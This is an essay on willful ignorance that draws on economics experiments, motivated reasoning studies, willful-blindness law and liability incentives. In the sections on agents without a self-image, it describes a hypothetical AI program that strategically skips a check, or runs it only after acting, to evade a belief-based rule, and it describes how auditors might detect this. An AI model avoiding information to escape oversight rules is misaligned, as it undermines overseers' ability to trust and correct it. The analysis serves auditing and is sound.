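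The main objection is that she relies too heavily on her starting credences. When she recognises one of the drivers who never swerve, she crashes and loses 10, although she knows she would lose only 1 by swerving. If her starting credence was wrong and a quarter of drivers never swerve, her policy loses 1.75 on average, and she would have done better to swerve every time. Two updateless agents with the same credences could also choose the same policy and crash into each other. A defender can correctly reply that the policy was the best available by the credences she had when she chose it, but this doesn't explain why she should keep deferring to those credences once she knows better.

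Ann also has to decide which of her beliefs count as her starting point. If she fixes her policy too early, she may know too little about other drivers to choose a good one. But if she reasons further first, she may work out that Bob will go straight. Going straight herself will then look like a certain crash, and she will choose to swerve.

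## Experiments on people who avoid inconvenient facts

We can calculate what Ann and the reservoir program gain from ignorance. Real people rarely do such calculations, but many still avoid facts that would make it harder to be selfish. Economists have mostly studied this with one simple game, in which a person divides a few dollars with a stranger.

### The moral wiggle room game

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, introduced the game. One participant, the decider, chooses between two options that pay both the decider and an anonymous recipient. The decider always earns $1 more from option A. What the recipient earns depends on which of two equally likely versions of the game they are playing:

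| Option | Decider gets | Recipient gets if their interests conflict | Recipient gets if their interests agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

Some deciders knew from the start that their interests conflicted with the other player's. They chose between a $6–$1 split in their own favor and $5 each. Others didn't know which version they were playing but could find out for free by clicking a button. Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, report that 44% of these deciders never clicked. Deciders who could avoid knowing were also significantly less generous than those who knew from the start.

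Shared responsibility also gave people an excuse to be unfair. Marginal Revolution's blog post *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006) describes another treatment with two deciders, in which the unfair split went ahead only if both chose it. Each of them was then much more likely to choose it. Dana and colleagues concluded that many people are fair when the consequences are clear mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. They call the freedom people get when the consequences are less clear *moral wiggle room*.

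Good's theorem makes the 44% puzzling. Suppose a decider values each dollar the recipient gets at 50 cents. If she doesn't click, she chooses A, and the recipient gets $3 on average, so the outcome is worth 6 + 0.5 × 3 = 7.5 to her. If she clicks, she will choose B when their interests conflict, which is worth 7.5, and A when they agree, which is worth 8.5. Her average is then 8, so she should click. A decider who cares only about her own money chooses A in every case, so clicking makes no difference to her. A decider who cares only about how much each person gets therefore has no reason to avoid the button.

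Larson and Capra (2009) repeated the experiment in *Exploiting moral wiggle room: Illusory preference for fairness?* and confirmed the finding. They used double-blind conditions, meant to stop even the experimenters from linking a choice to a person.

### Separating excuses from other motives

*Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined the results of 22 research projects that used versions of the game, covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. On average, 40% of participants stayed ignorant. Linh Vu reports in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that 55% of people chose the altruistic option when they knew the consequences, compared with 39% when they could avoid knowing.

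People who don't click to see the information may want an excuse to be selfish, but they may also be distracted or confused. To separate these reasons, Vu and colleagues compared people who clicked with people who were given the same information without asking for it. Those who clicked were 7 percentage points more likely to choose altruistically. Vu argues that if distraction and confusion were the only reasons for not clicking, the two groups would have been equally generous. She concludes that some people stayed ignorant at least partly because they wanted an excuse to be selfish.

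The gap supports a weaker conclusion than that. If 60% of people click and 62% of them are altruistic, while 55% of everyone is altruistic when told, then a little under half of the people who didn't click would have been altruistic if someone had told them. (This is a rough estimate, because the averages come from many different studies.) The rest would have taken the $6 anyway, so they had no use for the information. That alone could produce the 7-point gap, even if nobody was looking for an excuse. The people who matter most are those who would have been generous if told, because their ignorance changed what the recipient got. The gap doesn't show whether they were avoiding the truth or just not paying attention. In Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*, the researchers say they can't rule out that some people failed to click for other reasons.

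People who stay ignorant usually take the $6, but that doesn't show they are selfish. As tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026) observe in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, an ignorant decider has no plausible reason to choose anything else. The recipient can expect $3 from either option, so even a kind person who missed the button would take the $6.

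### What an action says about the person

Grossman and van der Weele (2017) offer an explanation based on self-image in *Self-Image and Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*. In their model, a person learns what she is like by observing her own choices, as an onlooker would. If she takes $6 knowing that this leaves the recipient with $1, she has strong evidence that she is selfish. If she takes it without finding out what the recipient gets, the evidence is weaker, because she can still think she would have been generous had she known.

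Suppose, in a simplified version with invented numbers, that 60% of people are caring and value each dollar the recipient gets at 10 cents, while everyone else values it at nothing. Everyone would also like to believe they are caring. Being certain of it is worth 80 cents, and being 60% sure is worth 48 cents.

Suppose first that everyone knows their interests conflict with the recipient's. A caring person gets 5 + 0.50 + 0.80 = 6.30 from B. From A she gets 6 + 0.10 = 6.10 and has to conclude that she is selfish, so she chooses B. A selfish person gets 5.80 from B and 6 from A, so he chooses A, and each person's choice therefore reveals whether they are caring or selfish.

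Now suppose people can choose whether to click, and nobody does. Not clicking then reveals nothing about them, so everyone stays 60% sure that they are caring. A caring person who takes the $6 in ignorance gets 6 + 0.30 + 0.48 = 6.78. If she clicked, she would get 6.30 when her interests conflicted with the other person's. When their interests agreed, she would choose A and get 6 + 0.50 + 0.48 = 6.98, assuming that this left her opinion of herself unchanged. Her average from clicking is 6.64, so clicking leaves her 14 cents worse off, even though the button is free and she would be generous if somebody told her the facts. A selfish person also loses by clicking, so nobody clicks.

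If some people cared much more about the recipient, they would click to make sure they helped. Not clicking would then count against a person, but less than clicking and then taking the money.

Free information can hurt the decider because her payoff depends on what she knows as well as on what happens. This violates Good's assumption, as a threshold rule does. In the example, taking the $6 lowers her self-regard by 48 cents' worth if she knows about the conflict and not at all if she doesn't.

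The working-paper version, *Self-image and strategic ignorance in moral dilemmas*, reports two experiments that support the model. In one, many people looked up the recipient's payoffs only after making their choice. Lack of interest can't easily explain this, but the model can, because looking afterwards no longer affects what people can infer about themselves from the choice. In the other, some people were willing to pay to stay ignorant.

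### Avoidance with nothing to gain

If people avoid the facts to protect their self-image, they should look at them when their self-image isn't at risk. *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns* (Exley and Kessler, 2023) tested this in six studies with 6,421 participants. In the main control condition, the decider's payment went to another participant, so the decider was choosing between two strangers. Nobody could be selfish, and anyone who wanted to look fair could click to see the facts and then choose the fair option.

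Most of the avoidance remained. In Exley and Kessler's first study, 67% of people didn't look when their own money was involved, and about 54% didn't look when it wasn't. That 13-point difference is about a fifth of the original avoidance. Across the six studies, the share of avoidance they could attribute to image concerns ranged from 14% to 34%. The two highest figures came from the two studies that paid the full $6 and $5, while the others paid a tenth as much. Exley and Kessler warn against reading too much into the exact percentages.

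One might object that people pay less attention when they have no money at stake. To check this, they ran another control condition in which the decider received both payments, and avoidance was almost the same as when both went to strangers. They also changed the payoffs so that the two payments could never conflict, and in some versions they made people say whether they wanted to look before they could choose an option:

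| Who gets the two payments | Can the payments conflict? | Must people say whether they want to look? | Did not look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider and recipient | Yes | No | 62–73% |
| Two strangers | Yes | No | 41–56% |
| Decider gets both | Yes | No | 55% |
| Decider and recipient | No | No | 44–47% |
| Two strangers | No | No | 43–45% |
| Decider and recipient | Yes | Yes | 21% |
| Decider and recipient | No | Yes | 25% |
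| Two strangers | No | Yes | 20% |

When the payments couldn't conflict, people could help a stranger at no cost to anyone by clicking to see which option was more helpful, but more than 40% didn't click. Over 90% chose the more helpful option when they knew which one it was, so they weren't indifferent to the stranger. Making people answer yes or no to seeing the information cut avoidance by about half to two thirds, so much of it was probably due to confusion, inattention or laziness.

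The last three rows suggest that once people had to say whether they wanted to look, avoidance was about as common without a selfish motive as with one. The figures come from separate studies, so the comparison is loose. The yes-or-no question may also have made ignorance harder to excuse, since people who have declined to press a button can't as easily tell themselves they overlooked it.

Over ten days, Tho Pesch and colleagues had the same 878 participants divide money between themselves and a charity, between two charities, and between two charities when one option was plainly better. Participants made each type of choice once with all the facts visible and once with some hidden. 22.5% avoided the facts when their own money was at stake, 20.4% when the two charities' interests could conflict, and 13.5% when one option was plainly better.

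Image concerns accounted for only about 9% of the avoidance when participants' own money was at stake, by Exley and Kessler's method of subtraction. But some participants avoided the facts only when choosing between two charities, perhaps to escape a hard decision, and they offset part of the effect in the averages. Tho Pesch and colleagues therefore looked for people who avoided the facts only when their own money was at stake, and who were generous when the facts were visible but selfish when they were hidden. These people made about 21% of the decisions to stay ignorant when their own money was at stake. They were moderately generous by disposition, as the self-image model predicts, since very generous people want the facts and very selfish people don't need an excuse.

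The 21% figure is also uncertain, because it rests on one decision of each kind per person, and someone who clicks carelessly could match the pattern by chance. Still, the two papers together make it hard to argue that most people who don't click are protecting their self-image. Some probably are, and the best evidence for this comes from the experiments in which people paid for ignorance or looked only afterwards.

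### Screens, norms and opponents

Avoidance also depends heavily on the setting. Grossman and Hua found ignorance rates from 16% to 73% in 14 published articles, with a median of 44%. Some of the variation follows incentives, with people looking more often when information is cheaper or when being fair costs them less. Other differences are harder to explain. In one experiment, putting the decision to look and the choice of payment on separate screens greatly reduced avoidance, but a similar change in another experiment made almost no difference.

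Hua (2025), in *I Didn't Know Either*, tested whether people are more willing to stay ignorant if they think others do. The 1,020 participants first guessed how many people in an earlier study had looked at the information. Hua then told some of them that 70% had stayed ignorant, told others that 30% or 10% had, and gave the rest no figure. Participants who were told 70% avoided the information more often than those who were told 30% or 10%, by 8 to 12 percentage points.

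Both the self-image model and conformity can explain this. In the self-image model, not looking is weaker evidence about a person's character when most people don't look. Without a message, participants who expected most others to stay ignorant stayed ignorant themselves 63% of the time, compared with 22% for everyone else. That difference may not show that beliefs about others affect behaviour, because people often assume that others are like them.

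Hua also tested whether people exaggerated how common ignorance was to excuse themselves. Half of the participants knew they would later be the decider when they guessed how many others stayed ignorant, and the other half didn't. Both groups made similar guesses, so there was no sign of self-serving beliefs. But asking participants about other people may have made them less likely to stay ignorant. Only 32% of those who received no message did so, compared with more than 60% in similar online samples.

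The effect of being able to avoid the facts also depends on who the other person is and the kind of decision. In *Moral wiggle room and group favoritism among political partisans*, about two thirds of participants avoided the facts whether or not their partner supported the same party. The chance to stay ignorant raised selfish choices by about 21 points towards opponents and about 32 points towards fellow partisans. People had been kinder to their own side when the consequences were clear, which left more room for selfish choices to increase. *No Moral Wiggle Room in an Experimental Corruption Game* found no such effect when participants could take bribes. It suggests that people in some places may not see taking the largest bribe as a serious violation, and so feel less need for an excuse.

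### Meat in the canteen

Diners who don't want to know how farms treat animals can avoid asking. Epperson and Gerster (2026) studied this behavior in *Willful Ignorance and Moral Behavior* (*Management Science*), using a laboratory experiment and data from university canteens. In both settings, willful ignorance about farming practices led people to eat more meat from intensive farms.

People who preferred to avoid free evidence about farming responded particularly strongly when they received it, so they can't have avoided it only because it wouldn't have changed their choices. They may have avoided it because it was relevant to what they ate. But their response disappeared within two weeks, so a canteen can't solve the problem by informing each diner once.

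Other evidence on meat is less clear. Grossman and Hua describe a 2025 study by Droz and colleagues that tested whether eating meat makes people avoid information about its harms, and found mixed results that depended on details of the design.

### Stopping when the answer is welcome

In all of these experiments, people avoided facts they hadn't observed, whereas the reservoir program only has to stop computing. The closest human parallel is a person who stops examining the evidence once it supports the conclusion they want.

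*Unpalatable truths* reports that people in Britain and the United States who were more committed to eating meat were quicker to close internet pop-ups about the minds of food animals. They treated information about the minds of pets much as other people did, so they weren't just impatient with pop-ups. However, the study did not randomly assign people's commitment to eating meat, so some other difference between the groups could explain the result.

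In 1992, the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez published better-controlled experiments in *Motivated Skepticism*. In one, students had to decide which of two other students was more intelligent, and believed they would have to work with the one they chose. They needed less information to decide that a dislikable student was the less intelligent of the two than to decide that he was the more intelligent.

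In two further experiments, participants tested their own saliva for an enzyme deficiency that Ditto and Lopez had invented. The test paper never changed colour. Some believed this meant they were healthy, and others believed it meant they had the deficiency. Those who thought they were getting bad news waited longer before deciding the test was finished, and were more likely to test again. They also rated the test as less accurate and thought of more reasons it might have gone wrong.

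A person with no preference might behave similarly. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that she has a deficiency and takes a test that is right 90% of the time. A good result lowers the chance to about 0.6%, so she can reasonably stop. A bad result raises it only to about 32%, so she should test again. People who expect to be healthy have good reason to be more sceptical of bad news, so stopping early doesn't by itself show a motive. This objection is weaker against the experiment with the two students, unless people take being dislikable as a sign of low intelligence.

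If the motive is real, these participants resemble the agent that stopped testing once it had two more reassuring results than alarming ones. But that agent's credences were always accurate. If Ditto and Lopez's participants doubted the test because they disliked the result, their beliefs were biased too, and would violate a rule that required accurate credences.

*Blissful Ignorance* treats willful ignorance as a case of a more general theory of belief formation with two motives. A person may want to be certain of one particular conclusion, or may just want to be certain of something. Somebody with the second motive might stop inquiring early after either good or bad news, so an experimenter has to compare what people do after each to tell the two motives apart.

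People can also avoid a conclusion by reasoning badly, even when they have all the facts. According to Grossman and Hua, Exley and Kessler's *Motivated Errors* (2024) documents people making self-serving mistakes in a variety of confusing decisions, mistakes that then justify selfish behaviour.

### Agents without a self-image

We can infer little from the 40% average about how often a computer program would avoid a fact. The rules of the game impose no penalty for knowing, so a program designed only to maximize its payments would lose nothing by clicking. For the people who avoided the button for strategic reasons, knowing carried a penalty only because they cared what their choice implied about them. The effect of other people's behaviour in Hua's experiment probably also depends on self-image or on a wish to conform. Language models are a less clear case, because they learn from human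 writing and might imitate the behaviour without having a self-image to protect. Experimenters have since given them the same game.

A threshold rule can give a program an incentive to avoid information, as self-image does for people, because the program can also lose something by knowing. Some of the findings in people require only this kind of incentive. People look at the consequences more often when they give up less by being fair, and a program would do the same because it would gain less by skipping the check. To stop gathering information selectively, an agent needs only a payoff that depends on its beliefs and control over when to stop.

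Programs could also share people's habit of looking afterwards. If a rule tests the reservoir program's credence only when it releases the water, the program can run the flood simulation a minute later without penalty, though it would need some use for the result, such as planning the next day's releases. If an auditor found that a program regularly ran a check just after acting and never before, that would be much stronger evidence of avoidance than a skipped check alone.

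The fading response in the canteens probably depends on human memory and habit, and it wouldn't occur in a program that stored the result and consulted it every time. Inattention has a closer equivalent in programs, which may skip a check only because their default settings don't include it. Exley and Kessler's participants often failed to look even when they had nothing to gain from not knowing, so an auditor has one more reason to compare a program with a copy trained without the penalty.

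## How law treats chosen ignorance, and how liability affects testing

A court cannot test a defendant's ignorance the way an auditor can test a program's, by comparing the program with a copy trained without the penalty for knowing. Yet many crimes require the prosecution to prove that the defendant knew a particular fact, such as that a bag held drugs, and a person who expects this can avoid looking in the bag. Courts in England and the United States have responded by treating some chosen ignorance as knowledge, under a doctrine called *willful blindness*.

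### From naval stores to deep fryers

The doctrine goes back to English cases of the 1860s, and the usual starting point is *R v Sleep* (1861). Sleep possessed copper, some of which bore the broad arrow, the mark of government property. The jury found that he had reasonable means of learning about the mark, but not that he knew of it, and the appeal judges quashed his conviction. One judge remarked that the jury had found neither that Sleep knew nor that he had wilfully shut his eyes, which implied that shutting his eyes would have been enough to convict him.

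In 1951 the English judge Patrick Devlin distinguished three degrees of knowledge. A person may actually know something, shut his eyes to an obvious means of knowing it, or merely neglect to make inquiries that a reasonable person would make. The third is *constructive knowledge*, which Devlin thought generally had no place in criminal law. Civil courts use it much more freely, often in the phrase "knew or should have known".

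The leading American case is *United States v. Jewell* (1976), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In a Tijuana bar, a stranger offered Jewell and a friend $100 to drive a car to Los Angeles. The friend refused because it "didn't sound right". Jewell accepted, and at the border officials found 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment between the trunk and the rear seat. An agent testified that Jewell had said he thought the car probably contained something illegal. Jewell had looked in the glove box, under the front seat and in the trunk, where he saw an empty space but didn't investigate it.

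The trial judge told the jury it could convict Jewell if his ignorance was "solely and entirely" the result of "a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth". The appeals court upheld the conviction by nine votes to four. It reasoned that deliberate ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge, and that in ordinary speech people "know" things they are not certain of. It also expected drug traffickers to take full advantage of any defense of deliberate ignorance.

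Anthony Kennedy, who later joined the Supreme Court, wrote the dissent. He pointed out that a child whose mother gives him a gift-wrapped package on holiday in Mexico might consciously choose to carry it home without learning what is inside, but he is innocent unless he thinks it very probably contains drugs. Kennedy preferred section 2.02(7) of the American Law Institute's 1962 Model Penal Code. Under that section, a person counts as knowing a fact if he is "aware of a high probability of its existence", unless he "actually believes that it ...".

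The Supreme Court gave its own test in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). Pentalpha had bought a deep fryer made by SEB, copied everything except its cosmetic features, and sold the copies to American retailers. Before selling them, it hired an attorney to check for patents but didn't tell him that it had copied SEB's design. He missed SEB's patent. SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing others to infringe the patent. The Court held that inducement requires knowledge that the induced acts infringe a patent.

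The Court accepted willful blindness in place of actual knowledge. To be willfully blind, a defendant must "subjectively believe that there is a high probability that a fact exists" and must "take deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact". The lower court had required only deliberate indifference to a known risk. The Supreme Court considered this too weak, since a known risk may be small and an indifferent person makes no effort to stay ignorant. Pentalpha still lost, because a jury could easily have found that it met the stricter test. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011), this was the Court's first holding that willful blindness can substitute for actual knowledge, and it potentially extends to every federal crime that requires knowledge.

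### The tests applied to Jewell

Suppose the jury believed Jewell's claim that he didn't know about the marijuana, and also believed the agent. The tests then give different answers:

| Test | What it requires | Does Jewell meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Positive knowledge | He was sure the car held drugs | No |
| Instruction at his trial | He was ignorant only because he meant to avoid the truth | Yes, on the jury's reading of his motive |
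| Model Penal Code | He thought drugs highly probable and did not believe they were absent | Yes, if "probably" means highly probable |
| *Global-Tech* | He thought drugs highly probable and acted deliberately to avoid learning | Uncertain, because he only left the space unexamined |
| Recklessness | He consciously ignored a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Yes, but his offenses required knowledge |
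| Constructive knowledge | A reasonable person would have examined the space | Yes, but his offenses required knowledge |

The Model Penal Code's test doesn't mention avoidance. A driver who is nearly sure that he is carrying drugs satisfies it even if he had no chance to look. *Global-Tech* requires avoidance, and its phrase "deliberate actions" could be read to exclude somebody who just stops looking. The Supreme Court cited *Jewell* with approval, so it probably didn't intend to excuse drivers like Jewell. Still, the wording doesn't fit omissions well, including the failure to run a computation.

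Even the broader versions of willful blindness leave out people who avoid learning what their own conduct will cause. The official comment on the Model Penal Code confines section 2.02(7) to existing facts, because the result of an act is still in the future when a person acts. The presence of marijuana in a car is an existing fact, for example, while the flooding of fields after a release of water is a result. Simons (2022), in *The Willful Blindness Doctrine*, reports that courts have not applied willful blindness to results such as a death. He notes that another doctrine, extreme indifference to human life, can cover similar cases, such as an arsonist who turns off a video feed from inside the house because she doesn't want to know whether somebody is likely to die.

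The other group avoids information before their suspicions become strong. *Must We Worry About Epistemic Shirkers?* (Bruno, 2024) takes an example from the Watergate scandal. The treasurer of President Nixon's re-election committee asked the campaign's finance chairman, Maurice Stans, why Gordon Liddy wanted $83,000. Liddy was planning a burglary of the Democratic Party's offices. Stans answered, "I do not want to know and you do not want to know". If Stans had only a vague suspicion, he didn't believe a crime was highly probable, and cutting the conversation short kept him from coming to believe it. The same is true of a man who avoids an HIV test when he thinks his chance of infection is one in five.

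Bruno asks how we can blame such people if blame requires being able to know that one is doing wrong. If we blame the earlier choice not to find out, the person might also have avoided learning that this choice was wrong, so we would need a still earlier choice to blame, and so on. Bruno replies that we need not keep going back, because someone who avoids facts that might reveal a moral obligation, and avoids them for that reason, has already recognized a risk of breaching one, and disregarding that risk is wrong in itself. This seems right as an account of blame, but the wrong it identifies is a kind of recklessness. A statute that requires knowledge would still not apply to Stans on these facts.

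### Whether the willfully blind are as guilty

Courts usually justify the doctrine by *equal culpability*, the claim that a willfully blind person deserves as much blame as one who knows. But a willfully blind person is less confident than a knowing one, which seems to make him less culpable. Simons compares two people who each carry a package of drugs, one nearly certain of what is inside and the other putting the chance at 20%. All else being equal, the first is more culpable because he was willing to take a much higher risk. The philosopher and legal scholar Alexander Sarch generalizes this to the principle that the more confident of two otherwise identical offenders is more to blame. Equal culpability therefore requires some other factor that makes up for the willfully blind person's lower confidence.

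According to Simons, the motive can do this. He describes willful blindness as recklessness plus a culpable reason for not finding out. The reason has to be culpable because people also leave suspicions unconfirmed for decent reasons. For example, a drug dealer's friend may fear violence if she asks questions. In an example from Sarch, a drug manufacturer declines to study a risk to a small number of patients because the delay would deny many others an immediate and substantial benefit. Even if that decision is wrong, it is nearly justified, and less blameworthy than selling the drug knowing that some patients will suffer severe harm.

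Sarch would therefore convict only people who breached a duty to inform themselves before acting. Douglas Husak and Craig Callender are more sceptical that willful ignorance is as culpable as knowledge. By their definition, a willfully ignorant person has good reason to suspect the fact, fails to use quick and reliable means of checking it, and wants to stay ignorant to escape blame or liability. They hold that such people are sometimes less and sometimes more culpable than those who know. They would require people to take reasonable steps to learn the facts, but would punish those who don't less severely than knowing offenders.

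Kennedy raised the same doubt in his *Global-Tech* dissent. He asked whether a lawyer who knowingly arranges for a client to lie in court is really no worse than one who avoids learning that the client is lying. He thought legislatures should settle such questions, and that judges shouldn't extend a law requiring knowledge to another state of mind merely because they find it equally bad.

Another argument for equal culpability is that the willfully blind person would most likely have done the same thing if he had known, but this fits some offenders better than others. Suppose two couriers each think there is a 70% chance that a bag contains drugs, and both carry it without looking. The first would have carried it even if she had known it contained drugs, and the second would have refused. The argument supports treating the first courier as though she knew, but her ignorance made no difference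 to what she did. The second carried the bag only because she hadn't looked. If the purpose of the law is to stop people from profiting by ignorance, it has to cover the second courier, and this argument gives no reason to treat her as though she knew.

Simons separates this kind of moral justification from practical ones, such as the difficulty of proving knowledge and white-collar defendants' use of "plausible deniability". The practical arguments would matter more if Congress required knowledge for more crimes. Sarch's *Beyond Willful Ignorance* discusses bills that would have made some form of knowledge the default requirement in federal criminal law, and describes the willful ignorance doctrine as a partial way around that requirement.

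### What people infer from not asking

Ordinary judgments of blame don't fully equate willful ignorance with knowledge either. *A Framework for Blaming Willful Ignorance* (Kirfel, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2025) reviewed experiments in which people judged agents who caused harm. People blamed willfully ignorant agents more than those who were ignorant by accident, but less than those who knew.

Kirfel and colleagues suggest that when an agent avoids information, people infer that the agent already suspected something, would have acted the same way with the information, and doesn't care much about others. There is some evidence for each inference. In one experiment, participants thought that a chief executive who had chosen not to learn about a product's harmful effects was more likely to have launched it even with full information. When the experimenters specified what the agent would have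 done, whether the ignorance was willful had less effect on blame. In another experiment, participants expected willfully ignorant defendants to steal when given a chance to divide money, and unsuspecting ones to share it equally. People also assign less blame when the information was hard to get.

The second inference can be mistaken. A person who stays ignorant for strategic reasons may turn down free information because it would change her decision. In the moral wiggle room game, some of the people who took the $6 without looking would probably have been generous if they had known what the other player would get. An observer who assumes that they would all have taken the money anyway will wrongly blame some of them for callousness.

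### When an injurer will investigate

Criminal courts deal with ignorance after a particular act, but rules about compensation also affect whether people investigate in the first place. Under *strict liability*, whoever causes a harm pays for it, however careful they were. Under *negligence*, they pay only if they took less care than they should have. The economist Steven Shavell showed in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992) that strict liability can lead an injurer to investigate exactly when doing so is worth the cost. Under negligence, the outcome depends on how courts decide what counts as enough care.

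An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a factory's waste has a 0.2 chance of being toxic, and toxic waste would do 100 of harm to the neighbours. A filter costs 30 and would reduce that harm to 40. The factory can also pay for a study that would show for certain whether the waste is toxic.

Without a study, leaving out the filter is cheaper overall, because the expected harm is 20, while installing the filter would bring the expected total to 30 + 0.2 × 40 = 38. With a study, the factory can install the filter only when the waste is toxic, so the expected total is 0.2 × (30 + 40) = 14 plus the price of the study. The study is therefore worth doing if it costs less than 6. The table shows what the factory itself expects to pay under each rule.

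| Rule | No study | Study costing 2 | Study costing 10 | When the factory studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 20 | 16 | 24 | Only at 2 |
| Negligence, judged by what it knew | 0 | 8 | 16 | Never |
| Negligence, judged by the true risk | 20 | 8 | 16 | At 2 and at 10 |
| Negligence, including failure to do a worthwhile study | 20 if a study costs 2, 0 if it costs 10 | 8 | 16 | Only at 2 |

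Under strict liability, the factory bears every cost and so makes the choice that is best overall. If the court judges its care only by what it knew, the factory pays nothing, because it was reasonable not to filter waste that was probably harmless. The factory then has a reason for strategic ignorance. It would refuse even a free study, because the chance of having to buy a filter would raise its expected cost from 0 to 6.

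A court can remove this advantage by judging the factory as if it had known the true risk. But the factory may then investigate too much. Once it has found toxic waste and installed the filter, it has taken enough care and no longer pays for the remaining harm of 40, which the neighbours bear instead. The factory therefore gains from a study that costs 10, even though the study is worth less than 10 to everyone combined.

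The last rule gives the right incentive at both prices. Under this form of constructive knowledge, the court holds the factory responsible for what it could have found out, but only if finding out was worth the cost. The court therefore has to estimate what a study would have cost and how useful it would have looked in advance. Strict liability doesn't require those estimates, but it works only if the factory can pay and investigating doesn't change its chances of having to pay.

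### When testing or monitoring creates liability

The economists Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985) that a duty to disclose can also discourage testing. Suppose a seller has a device that is equally likely to be reliable, and worth 100 to buyers, or unreliable, and worth 20. A test costs 5 and shows which it is. The seller can prove a test result, but buyers can't tell whether a seller who discloses nothing has tested.

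If disclosure is voluntary, the seller can't profit by staying ignorant. Suppose buyers assumed that a silent seller hadn't tested and offered the average value of 60. The seller could then test in secret, charge 100 after a good result and stay silent after a bad one, earning an average of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60 − 5 = 75. Buyers will expect this, so they will take silence as bad news and offer only 20. The seller's best choice is then to test, which earns 55 on average.

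Suppose instead that the law requires sellers to disclose any test result they have, with penalties that make concealment unprofitable. Silence now shows that the seller hasn't tested, so buyers offer 60. Testing would also bring in 60 on average, but it costs 5, so the seller doesn't test. The law is meant to inform buyers, but they learn less than they would without it. This happens because the law makes the seller's ignorance believable, which was the main difficulty for agents who wanted to influence others by not knowing something. A duty to test as well as disclose would avoid the problem, but regulators would have to decide which tests are worth requiring.

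The law professor Jennifer Arlen described a related problem inside companies in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994). American law can hold a company liable for its employees' crimes, which should encourage the company to monitor its employees. Monitoring deters some crimes, but it also produces evidence of the others that the government may obtain.

Suppose a company's employees commit ten frauds a year and the government detects one of them. Monitoring would reduce the frauds to four, but the government would detect two of those. With a fine of $1 million for each detected fraud, monitoring would raise the company's expected fines from $1 million to $2 million, not counting the cost of the monitoring itself. Raising the fine to $5 million would discourage monitoring even more, because monitoring would then add $5 million in expected fines instead of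 $1 million.

Arlen considered remedies such as lower fines for companies that monitor and legal protection for the evidence they collect. If the fine in this example fell to $400,000 for a company with a monitoring program, its expected fines would be $800,000. The company would then save money by monitoring as long as the program cost less than $200,000. The result for strict liability in the factory example doesn't apply here because investigating changes how often the company pays.

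### Engineers who don't read patents

Patent law has led some firms to avoid information for fear of liability. Patents are public so that others can learn from them. But American courts can triple the damages when infringement is willful, and knowing about a patent helps to show that the infringement was willful. In its 2003 report *To Promote Innovation*, the Federal Trade Commission reported that some participants in its hearings didn't read competitors' patents for fear of triple damages. The law professor Mark Lemley wrote in *Ignoring Patents* (2008) that companies and their lawyers tell engineers not to read patents when starting their research.

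Reading patents can help a company avoid infringing them, but patents are numerous and their boundaries are often unclear. An engineer who reads a hundred may be unable to tell whether the company infringes several of them, and if one later leads to a lawsuit, the patent holder can show that the company knew about it. The Commission warned that not reading patents could lead companies to duplicate work and choose research plans that infringe. It recommended finding willful infringement only when a company had received written notice from the patent holder or had deliberately copied an invention it knew to be patented. Merely reading a patent would then carry much less risk.

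*Global-Tech* made it legally riskier for a company to have a policy of not reading patents. In *Motiva Patents v. Sony* (2019), a federal court in Texas let a claim against the phone maker HTC proceed based on an allegation that it had such a policy. It is debatable whether such a policy meets the Supreme Court's test, because a company that reads no patents may not think it highly probable that any particular patent exists.

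### The costs of the legal remedies

Broader duties to find out lead to more inquiry, some of it wasteful. The factory that bought a study for 10 spent more than the study was worth because the court judged it by facts it didn't have. Inquiry can also harm other people. A courier company that had to know what was in every parcel would have to open them all.

Under broad rules, courts can also convict people who were only careless. Shortly after *Global-Tech*, Walsh (2011) warned in *The Supreme Court’s Willful Blindness Doctrine Opens the Door*, a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation, that the decision could lead to more wrongful convictions. Simons is more sympathetic to the doctrine in principle but thinks it is highly problematic in practice. He wants courts to narrow it considerably or, preferably, suspend it until research shows that they can apply it accurately and fairly.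 He also calls for studies of how jurors and lawyers understand terms such as "knowledge" and "deliberate avoidance".

Jurors must be sure beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant thought the fact highly probable. They could easily convict him instead because the fact itself was highly probable, or because he ought to have checked. Robbins (1990), in *Ostrich Instruction*, criticized the "high probability" definition for related reasons. To protect careless defendants, the Ninth Circuit's current model instruction, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, bars jurors from finding knowledge if the defendant was "simply negligent, careless, or foolish".

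It is also hard to prove why someone didn't find something out. Husak and Callender's definition includes a wish to escape blame or liability, which would spare people who had a better reason for not looking. The Ninth Circuit dropped any such requirement in *United States v. Heredia* (2007), so prosecutors there don't have to prove that the defendant stayed ignorant in order to have a defense. This makes the doctrine easier to apply but protects people with innocent motives less. Heredia said she first suspected the car contained drugs while driving on a highway, where she couldn't safely stop to look. The court said a judge could tell jurors to consider a safety concern like this, but didn't have to.

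Kennedy thought courts could manage without the doctrine, because evidence that someone avoided learning a fact is often also evidence that he knew it. But the majority in *Jewell* argued that many couriers can truthfully say they don't know what they are carrying, so without the doctrine an honest jury would have to acquit them.

In practice, courts depend heavily on avoidance leaving evidence. Pentalpha's president, John Sham, held many American patents himself and knew that products sold abroad usually carry no American patent markings. He also withheld from his own attorney the one fact that would have helped. When asked about this, he said only that a patent search isn't an easy job, and the Supreme Court could think of no motive for withholding the fact except deniability. If Pentalpha had never ordered a patent search, SEB could not have pointed to a misled attorney, and its case would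 have been weaker.

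## What experiments show about language models

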